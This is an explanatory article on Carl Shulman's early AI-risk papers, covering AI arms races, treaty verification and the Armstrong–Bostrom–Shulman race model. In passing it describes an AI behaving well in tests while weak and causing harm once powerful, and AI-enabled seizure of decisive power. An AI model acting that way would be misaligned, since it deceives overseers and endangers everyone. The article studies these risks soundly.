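# Carl Shulman's early papers on AI risk, 2009–2014, and their influence on AI strategy

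## Carl Shulman's papers of 2009 to 2014 and the ideas they assume

Carl Shulman is a Canadian-American researcher who writes about the long-term consequences of artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2009 and 2014 he wrote or co-wrote about a dozen papers, most of them very short, on what might happen if machines matched and then surpassed human beings at intellectual work. The papers discuss whether states would race to build such machines, when a machine would have reason to fight its makers, how copies of human minds might organise themselves, and how hard such machines are likely to be to build. These questions now belong to a field called AI strategy, which concerns what governments, companies and research groups should do about advanced AI, rather than how to engineer a particular safe system. The best-known book in the field is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick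 Bostrom, who co-wrote several papers with Shulman.

### Philosophy, law, finance and two institutes

Shulman came to the subject from outside computer science. According to *Carl Shulman*, a profile on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, he took a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Harvard, attended New York University School of Law, and worked at the law firm Reed Smith and the hedge fund Clarium Capital. His papers from these years deal with treaties, incentives, selection pressures and forecasts, and none proposes a design for an AI. An undated biography at World Transformed describes his research focus as the consequences of different routes to machine intelligence and the use of existing data, such as evolutionary history, to judge how feasible each route is.

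His main base was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He was a volunteer there for much of the period. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded just after he took that post, Luke Muehlhauser says that the institute hired Shulman as a researcher at the end of summer 2011, after "lots of volunteer work" that included three of the papers below. This is consistent with Karnofsky (2011), who in earlier notes of an interview with the institute's staff for the charity evaluator GiveWell listed four full-time employees, on salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, and did not include Shulman. Karnofsky did record that Shulman and Anna Salamon, who was on the payroll, were trying to place the group's ideas in academic venues.

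Shulman seems to have left his paid post at MIRI within a little over two years of being hired. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a notice dated 27 November 2013, describes one of his papers as work from "his time as a MIRI research fellow". He also spent part of early 2012 as director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social benefit.

His link with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, is harder to date. The EA Forum profile lists him as a research associate there but gives no year. He was working with FHI researchers by 2010, when he wrote a conference paper with Anders Sandberg of FHI, and Bostrom co-wrote all his journal articles from the period.

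### The papers

The co-authors and venues in the table below come from MIRI's publication list. The word counts, which include references, come from Timelines' *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, which Issa Rice compiled. AP-CAP and ECAP are the Asia-Pacific and European conferences on computing and philosophy. "Not recorded" means that MIRI's list gives the venue but not whether the paper was refereed.

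| Year | Paper | Co-authors | Kind of publication | Peer reviewed | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* | Henrik Jonsson, Nick Tarleton | Conference paper, AP-CAP | Not recorded | 1,900 |
| 2009 | *Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence* | Nick Tarleton, Henrik Jonsson | Conference paper, AP-CAP | Not recorded | 1,800 |
| 2009 | *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* | Stuart Armstrong, or none (sources differ) | Conference paper, ECAP | Not recorded | 1,800 |
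| 2010 | *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* | None | Institute working paper | No | 3,700 |
| 2010 | *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* | None | Institute working paper | No | 3,600 |
| 2010 | *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* | Anders Sandberg | Conference paper, ECAP | Not recorded | 2,400 |
| 2010 | *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* | Joshua Fox (first author) | Conference paper, ECAP | Not recorded | 2,400 |
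| 2010 | *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Eliezer Yudkowsky (first author) and five others | Institute working paper | No | 2,800 |
| 2011 | Extended abstract on AI arms races | None | Abstract posted online | Not recorded | – |
| 2012 | *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence? Evolutionary Arguments and Selection Effects* | Nick Bostrom | Journal article, *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Yes | 11,500 |
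| 2013 | *Racing to the Precipice: A Model of Artificial Intelligence Development* | Stuart Armstrong (first author), Nick Bostrom | FHI technical report; journal article in *AI & Society*, 2016 | Journal version only | 3,700 |

Only two of the eleven papers were published in peer-reviewed journals, one of them not until 2016. Another journal article, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (with Bostrom, *Global Policy*, 2014), is from the same period but is about human biology. Shulman also gave at least two talks on brain emulation that never became papers. One, with Salamon in August 2011, was about emulation as a platform for building safe AI. Another, in December 2012, was about whether untrustworthy emulations could help to make trustworthy ones. Timelines notes that Bostrom's bibliography in *Superintelligence* lists the 2012 talk as a "paper", though a search turned up only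 a video.

The authorship of *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) is unsettled. MIRI credits the paper to Shulman and Armstrong, while Timelines gives no co-author and Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it under Shulman alone. The last two sources are not quite independent, since Stafforini contributed to the timeline.

The two machine-ethics papers differ somewhat from the rest. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton pointed out that researchers in machine ethics usually assume agents that are less capable than people and that designers improve step by step within a human society. They noted that neither assumption need hold for agents at or above human level. In *Which consequentialism?* (2009), they argued that the instruction to act for the best consequences leaves many variables open, and that moral intuitions about these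 variables conflict, so machine ethics will need help from moral psychology.

### Four ideas the papers take for granted

The papers are too short to explain much background, and they mostly assume four ideas that were already circulating among their likely readers.

The first is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability that begins when AIs can do the research that improves AIs. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes a 1965 passage in which Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. Suppose an AI needs one year to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next doubling takes the same amount of research, the successor finishes it in six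 months, the one after that in three, and so on. The total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds two years however many doublings one adds, though physical limits would stop the process at some point. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research as the last, every step lasts a full year, and ability grows at a steady exponential rate without an explosion. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends heavily on how quickly the research gets harder, which Good's observation does not settle.

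Shulman did not try to settle it in these papers either. In an extended abstract on arms races, Shulman (2011) adopted the account of the intelligence explosion that the philosopher David Chalmers had published the year before. Chalmers had allowed that people might be able to set off an intelligence explosion but choose not to, or choose to go slowly. He called these possibilities "motivational defeaters". Much of Shulman's work on strategy starts from them, because competition between states might undo a choice to go slowly.

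Whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Sandberg and Bostrom had surveyed the engineering in a 2008 FHI technical report, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. The idea matters for strategy because software is easy to copy. Training a human tax lawyer takes years, but an emulation of that lawyer could be copied a thousand times in an afternoon, given enough computers to run the copies. Each copy would have the same training, memories and loyalties. Shulman had already worked through some consequences of this in two blog posts in November 2008.

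"Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Examples would be a world government that no country could defy or an AI that controlled every army. The term covers democratic world federations as well as global dictatorships. The present world is not a singleton, since no agency can bind the United States and China against the will of both. The idea is relevant to AI because an intelligence explosion confined to one project could, in principle, give that project the power to create a singleton.

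Existential risk, another of Bostrom's terms, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one, while a pandemic that killed a billion people would not be one if civilisation recovered. On many moral views, existential catastrophes are much worse than other disasters because the loss includes all the later generations who would have lived or lived well. A paper can therefore treat a modest probability of losing control of AI as more important than a much larger probability of an ordinary disaster.

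### A small circle and its main dispute

The liveliest argument about AI risk before the first of Shulman's papers took place on a blog in late 2008. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's leading theorist, debated whether AIs would be able to improve themselves very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange, including two guest posts by Shulman.

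Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He argued that nobody should believe such a plan without strong reasons, and gave Douglas Engelbart's work as a discouraging example. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which no small group can supply. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

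Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart is the wrong comparison. In his comments he stressed what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains. The Engelbart case does seem to be decent evidence that a lead in tools fails to compound while people do the inventing, but it is much weaker evidence about the case in dispute, in which the tools do the inventing.

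If Hanson was right, many firms and countries would have advanced AI at about the same time, and the familiar economics of competition would apply. If Yudkowsky was right, the first successful project might determine the outcome for everyone, and its rivals would know this in advance. Shulman's work on arms races takes the second possibility seriously. The 2011 abstract describes the potential for small differences in research progress to produce "massive military disparities". Hanson listed conditions that would narrow or widen the gap between competitors, including how many there are and how much they can learn about each other's efforts. Yudkowsky added that competitors with different values would be less willing to share what they know. Similar variables appear in the race model that Shulman published with Armstrong and Bostrom five years later.

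Very few people worked on such questions. According to the interview notes from early 2011, the Singularity Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), reviewing the question of human-level AI and its consequences, named only ten earlier authors, beginning with Alan Turing in 1950. Most had written about whether machines would surpass people, and hardly any about what governments should do if that looked likely. With so little to list, the *AI risk bibliography (draft)* of 2012 included unpublished manuscripts by Bill Hibbard and Stuart Armstrong alongside popular books by Hugo de Garis and Ray Kurzweil.

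The institute published little in journals, partly by choice. Muehlhauser explained that more people read blog posts and preprints than journal articles, that much of the work on a paper comes after the important ideas are written down, and that publication takes four months to two years. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", with the conceptual work already done. Karnofsky told the staff that he saw few achievements an outsider could check, and that their existing publications were in philosophy, "which is of questionable relevance in my view".

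Both attitudes make Shulman's work harder to assess. A conference paper of 1,800 words can state an argument but has no space to defend it against a determined critic, and most of these papers have no refereed version. When a group develops its ideas in emails, drafts and conversation, a later author may also pick one up with no publication to cite. Assessing these papers therefore means asking whether their arguments hold, given their premises and what has happened since, and who used those arguments and whether they gave credit. Some hold that later AI strategy, and *Superintelligence* in particular, took a great deal from Shulman with little acknowledgement. The evidence for or against that is in citations, endnotes and acknowledgements.

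## The 2009 paper on arms control: how AI differs from nuclear weapons

By 2009 several writers had called for regulation to slow the development of advanced AI and give people time to make it safe. Others replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and some of them cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Shulman discussed how intelligent software, whether programmed from scratch or copied from human brains, differs from the historical experience with nuclear weapons.

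Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 extended abstract on arms races gives the fullest statement of the argument. It is easy to confuse with the 2009 paper, which may be why sources disagree about who wrote the 2009 paper. The web version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) cites that paper by title alone, while the PDF version credits it to Shulman and Armstrong.

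In 2011 the two authors named three ways a race to an intelligence explosion would differ from the race to the atomic bomb. A small lead in research could turn into a huge military gap, the research itself could cause a catastrophe, and a treaty would be harder to verify and enforce.

### How a lead of months could matter

Shulman and Armstrong were more concerned about AI speeding up research than about AI weapons as such. A government might run an AI version of the Manhattan Project to get advanced AI months or years before anyone else. It could then set off an intelligence explosion and apply the faster research to everything, including weapons. Drones, by contrast, had become much more important by 2011 without upsetting the balance between the leading militaries, because a country slightly behind in drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack.

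If automated research runs ten times as fast as human research, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. At a hundred times the speed, it equals fifty years. Rivals slightly behind by the calendar would then be many technological generations behind. "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" argues that a lead of one generation is unlikely to be decisive against a nuclear-armed opponent, but that a lead of many generations is much more likely to let the leader disarm its rivals safely.

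To judge whether anyone would get a lead that long, they looked at when the first five nuclear powers each tested a bomb.

| Country | First test | Years after the previous country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 4 |

The Soviet and British gaps would probably have been longer without help. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and British scientists had formally taken part in it. So delays of several years seem normal even between great powers that badly want the same weapon.

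The dates are decent evidence that a lead of months or years is possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI than they look. The countries did not all start at the same time, so the table does not measure how far behind each would have been in a straight race. Theft may also work better with software. A country that stole a bomb design still had to produce the plutonium, while one that copies a finished AI system needs only computers to run it. The paper lists the balance between a project's internal growth and the spread of its technology as a question for a full-length version. This is roughly the question that Hanson and Yudkowsky had left open in 2008.

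The American nuclear monopoly also lasted only four years. To keep it, the United States would have had to sacrifice many lives and resources. Shulman and Armstrong expected that an AI leader could keep its monopoly with far smaller sacrifices if the speed-up in research was large. The history of nuclear testing provides no evidence about whether it would be. The assumption of a large speed-up comes from the theory of the intelligence explosion, so the military argument is no stronger than that theory.

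The political scientist James Fearon doubts the last step, that a technological lead would let a state disarm its rival. His argument appears in a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of task.) Fearon argues that a disarming strike is extremely complicated and that nobody can test one against a real opponent. The defender can also use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its command systems off from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. He concludes that even a state with a massive AI-driven advantage in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

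Such a strike would have to be almost perfect. If a defender has 500 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, about five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is under 1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.99 per cent per warhead, on the first attempt. This seems a strong objection to the idea that a modest lead would be enough. It is less clear how far it applies to a lead worth fifty years of research, because the attacker's sensors would be decades more advanced than the defender's decoys and hiding places.

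*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is less reassuring on the same point. It argues that AI-based intelligence work could make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems very quickly. Each nuclear power would then have to assume a higher risk of losing its arsenal. Even if Fearon is right about the engineering, leaders may act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that fear of a first strike could provoke a preventive attack whether or not the first strike would work. A short lead might therefore also endanger the country that holds it.

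### When the research itself is the hazard

Some Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Their informal calculations at the time suggested that this was extremely improbable. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller reached the same conclusion in a more formal study in 1946, a year after the first explosion. Shulman and Armstrong observed that a study done afterwards would have protected nobody if the answer had been different.

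They took a fairly narrow lesson from the episode. Since the physicists thought the risk was tiny, no political leader ever had to choose between a decisive weapon and a serious chance of destroying the world. There is therefore little historical evidence of how leaders would make that choice, which the authors thought advanced AI might force on them. They cited a range of scholars who saw a real risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, partly because an AI might behave well in tests while it was weak and cause harm once it was powerful.

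Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, find the same study more reassuring. They see the Manhattan Project as a gathering of the best scientists, who worried about global risks, and contrast it with sloppier later programmes. The Soviet military, for instance, exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian scientists dropped explosives meant for their first bomb while assembling it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a first concentrated effort on AI might also be more careful than later ones. The 1946 study is awkward evidence for this because, although it shows that the scientists took the question seriously, the proper check came after the experiment.

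Shulman and Armstrong thought it "very probable" that developers could avoid these risks with plenty of time and a centralised, careful effort, because they could drop a dangerous line of research and take up a safer one. Developers in a race would not have that time. Each would have a reason to accept more risk than humanity as a whole would want, because an accident would threaten everybody, while the benefits of winning would go mostly to the winner.

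The paper gives computing power as an example. A developer with more of it can speed up research by running AIs much faster than human thought or by running a great many copies. But people can then no longer follow in detail what the AIs are doing. AIs that make decisions at that pace also need very general methods for making them, and general methods are harder to predict and constrain. A cautious developer would hold back some of its computing power and fall behind, so the front-runners would tend to be the developers who were most optimistic about the danger or most careless about it.

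A little anecdotal evidence suggests that soldiers would reason this way. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a footnote in which Chalmers describes a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that business now has a similar problem, because rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. He expects the consequences to get worse as AI becomes more capable.

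Sarah Kreps disagrees with him about speed. She thinks the dangerous time is a long period before AGI when no state knows what its rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. She may well be right about wars that start through miscalculation, but her argument doesn't address the risk of an accident, which distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons in the 2011 abstract. Competitors who think a few months will decide everything are also unlikely to be as open as she hopes.

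### More to gain from a treaty, and less chance of one

These two differences give states a stronger reason to agree on AI than they had to agree on nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that one more nuclear power is unwelcome but tolerable, because deterrence is fairly stable and existing nuclear powers protect their allies. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But one more country on the edge of an intelligence explosion would expose every other country to both an accident and military domination. A nuclear war that killed billions would also probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while AIs that killed billions probably would not.

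Restricting AI, unlike restricting nuclear weapons, means giving up large economic and humanitarian gains now to avoid a danger that is distant and hard to predict, so the two authors thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risk. They had more hope for agreements that let development continue under stricter safety rules, with the benefits shared among all the powers.

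Even an agreement of that kind would need verification. Inspectors can look for the rare materials and large, specialised equipment that a nuclear programme needs. AI research, they wrote in 2011, needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, so verification would require incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers throughout every country that signed.

Punishment is a separate problem, and I think the abstract's brief remark on it deserves more attention than it has had.

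A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can expect sanctions or worse even if other states find out late. With AI, other states would have to detect the violation before an intelligence explosion was complete, because afterward the violator might be strong enough to ignore any punishment.

Let d be the chance of detection in time, P the penalty the cheat then suffers, and G the gain if nobody stops it. A cheat should expect to lose on average when d × P is larger than (1 − d) × G, that is, when d exceeds G / (G + P). If the gain is ten times the penalty, inspectors need a 91 per cent chance of catching the project early enough. If later sanctions could still take away nine tenths of the gain, as they might with a nuclear programme, a chance of just over one half would be enough. AI inspectors would need to be much more reliable than nuclear inspectors, even though Shulman and Armstrong considered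 AI projects harder to catch in time.

The nuclear record is also less encouraging than people tend to assume. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Ted Greenwood, who judged in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and could achieve while the agreement lasted. He allowed one possible exception on the Soviet side, a limit on the number of warheads per missile. If Greenwood is right, nuclear treaties mostly restrained the use of technology that states already had, while an AI treaty of the kind Shulman and Armstrong wanted would have to restrain research.

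### AI systems as inspectors and enforcers

Shulman suggested that AI itself could help verify compliance. In the 2009 paper he noted that narrow or early general AI systems could analyse the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping, making it easier to check that nobody was building something more advanced. In his 2010 paper on brain emulations he added that a machine inspector could have full access to a country's secrets but be able to report only treaty violations. This would remove one of the main objections to intrusive inspections if both sides could trust the machine, but establishing that trust is itself a difficult verification problem.

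In the 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong made a quite different proposal. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone and then "go slow" on the later, more dangerous steps. They would hardly need the kind of agreement that inspectors help rough equals to keep, since the other powers could not refuse.

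Under this second idea, the prospect of becoming the enforcer makes it more worthwhile to win the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent. Turchin and Denkenberger make a similar complaint about plans to use the first AI to take control of the world, which they say create a motive to militarise AI. They also consider an international agency, but conclude that it would have to act so much faster than the nuclear inspectorate that it would amount to a world government for AI. They think it would get little support unless a spectacular accident came first. Shulman and Armstrong themselves warned that a national monopoly could become permanent, possibly as a totalitarian state.

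### Verifying a treaty today

The claim about researchers and hardware has aged the most. It is still literally true, but the hardware for the most advanced systems now fills enormous buildings. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, a good part of the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site that size needs power lines, cooling and many chips, and would be very hard to hide from satellites.

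Chips are also a bottleneck. Turchin and Denkenberger looked for scarce inputs that a ban could target and found that chip factories were the rarest, with around 200 in the world as of 2017, costing billions of dollars. Inspectors could in principle follow chips from the factory to the data centre, much as they follow nuclear material. Turchin and Denkenberger cautioned that controlling the factories works slowly, since enough computers to create advanced AI probably exist already.

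Better algorithms weaken the case further. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A project that needs 1,000 megawatts today would then need about 31 after five years on the same chips, and far more sites could hold it. A treaty that only covered the largest sites would gradually stop covering the dangerous projects. Its members would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

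Inspectors could also see a data centre without knowing what its computers are doing. An intelligence explosion, as the 2011 abstract uses the term, consists of AIs doing research, which may look the same from outside as AIs answering customers' questions. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call AI an arms control "dead zone" for much the same reason. Nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and occupies a narrow niche, while civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets.

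Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) likewise thought that a total ban on military AI was unworkable, but that states could prohibit some applications if they had clear rules and could verify compliance. Both proposals might help on the battlefield, but they do little about the danger that Shulman and Armstrong had in mind, because a system that automates AI research could be entirely civilian until its owner finds a military use for the results.

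Nuclear arms control may still offer lessons in how to verify an AI treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several problems that inspectors have faced before, such as protecting sensitive information and verifying nationwide inventories of items with both civilian and military uses. It also notes that states were less willing to pay for AI verification because AI security was a fairly low priority, though this might change. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence website, also questions whether violations would be detected soon enough for detection to be useful, and argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

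The 2011 claim now looks too pessimistic about finding the largest projects, but about right on what happens inside them and on small covert projects. The point about late punishment does not depend on the size of the building.

Companies and governments have paid more attention to AI security since 2011. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, in a post called *Governance of superintelligence*, proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested that it could track computing power and energy use. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, countries including the United States and China acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. A year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the declaration nor the agreement limits AI research or provides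 for inspections.

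## The 2013 race model: why rival teams cut safety

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong argued that developers who hold back for safety's sake in an arms race will fall behind, leaving optimistic and careless developers in the lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that the problem can arise even when no developer is optimistic or careless. Every team in their model knows exactly how much risk it is running and wants to avoid a disaster, but still cuts safety because a rival would otherwise overtake it.

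### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers build nothing, so their precautions have no direct effect.

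A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Even a middling value implies great enmity if the disaster is human extinction. A team with e = 0.5 is indifferent between a rival's certain safe win and a coin toss between its own safe win and extinction.

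The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains 1 point of score. If µ is 10, the capability gap between two teams is usually larger than that, so recklessness seldom changes the winner. If µ is 0.1, a reckless team can beat any careful one.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader picks a safety level s. If the follower stays behind, it can expect (1 − e) × s, the value of a rival's safe win times the chance of one. To overtake, the follower has to make up the lead of d as well, so it must set its own safety just below s − d. It can then expect about s − d, since its own safe win is worth 1. Overtaking pays when

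s − d > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of d/e and no more, or full safety if d/e is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would have an expected payoff of 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking with a safety level just under 0.4, so it would overtake. When the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the follower, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

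Armstrong and his co-authors derive the same rule in a few lines. They do not give the follower's safety level, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as (1 − e) times the leader's. In the example that is 0.2, which makes the two scores equal, and the 2013 model gives ties to the more capable team. The follower never builds anything, but the result holds only if it is ready to build at that low level of safety. If it were more cautious, the leader could be more cautious too and still win.

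Under this rule, two equally capable teams take no precautions if there is any enmity between them.

### More rivals, more enmity and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. They did so under three conditions: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

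| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A larger µ makes the race safer under every condition, because a team gains less of an advantage by taking risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought that people could do little to change µ, which depends mostly on the technology, except steer research towards approaches that reward risk-taking less.

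More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the second team, which averages µ/(n + 1) for n teams. The average gap shrinks from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. With µ at 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and about 0.5 per cent with five.

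The authors concluded from the model that groups should merge. A reader of *AI arms race*, a forum post that presented the paper for discussion, concluded that we should "hope for a monopoly on AI". This follows from the model only because the model treats every safe win as equally good for the world. The permanent national monopoly that Shulman and Armstrong had warned about in 2011 would therefore count as a success if it were won safely.

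Lower enmity always reduces the risk too. The 2013 paper suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a pledge by firms to share extreme profits. Such a pledge should work much like lower enmity, since the losers would gain more from a rival's safe win.

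But low enmity reduces risk less when teams can't see each other's capability. With two teams, µ at 1 and an enmity of only 0.05, the formulas give a 5 per cent risk if capabilities are public and 37 per cent if each team knows only its own. A team that raises its safety might lose to a weaker and more reckless rival, so each team would rather win itself, even at a low level of safety.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

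"Racing to the Precipice" describes it as surprising that information increases the risk. The second row of the table, with two teams, full enmity and µ at 2, illustrates why.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. But it also adds a 10 per cent risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore stay at full safety.

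When both teams know both capabilities, the leader can still maintain full safety in the quarter of races where the gap is 1 or more. In the other three quarters it can't, so the average risk across all races rises from zero to 42 per cent. Learning that a rival is far behind doesn't reduce the risk here, because the teams were already as safe as they could be.

If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 per cent. A strong team expects to win and has a lot to lose from an accident, so it cuts safety less. A weak team cuts safety heavily because it will seldom win and have to bear the risk. A dangerous winner therefore requires both teams to be weak, whereas under full knowledge it only requires them to be close in capability. When µ is large, two teams are more often close than both weak. With µ at 4, the risk is 8 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 23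 per cent under full knowledge.

The pattern has limits, some of which the paper notes. When both µ and enmity are low, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge, as in the third row. The paper also says that private knowledge is safer at full enmity, but its formulas make the two equally safe when µ is 1 or less. Total ignorance is never more dangerous than either. The paper describes total ignorance as close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be.

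### When a small lead may still lose

The race to the bottom in the two-team case depends on the follower being certain to win if its score is even slightly higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this certainty with chance. In their version, two states face the same choice about safety, but a lead in the final score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 wins about 73 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 5, and 98 per cent when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model, including the d/e rule.

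Luck generally makes the race safer, since a small cut in safety does less to improve the chance of winning. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but knowing about one's rival adds danger only in decisive races. In the plotted case, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, states that find they are far apart compete less, and states in close races are less desperate.

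Whether rival labs should know about each other therefore depends on decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead wins. "Racing to the Precipice" acknowledges that decisiveness is hard to quantify, but says it is probably low early in a field's development and high near the end. If so, openness might help at first and do harm later.

They illustrate the argument with the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production without showing the missiles, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American total was over 1,000. The case fits their claim that a state which wrongly thinks it is behind will take risks. But they chose the example because it fits, and it mostly concerns the size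 of the American buildup rather than its safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. If every competitor runs dangerous tests on the way, a loser can cause the disaster. This raises the risk because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to AI development than the original model.

The conclusion that a wide gap lowers risk is less secure. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can wait until they have learned how to make a technology less risky. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that model as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Widening the leader's lead, which the d/e rule seems to support, could therefore raise the risk between bitter rivals.

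### Earnings on the way and setbacks that hurt only one team

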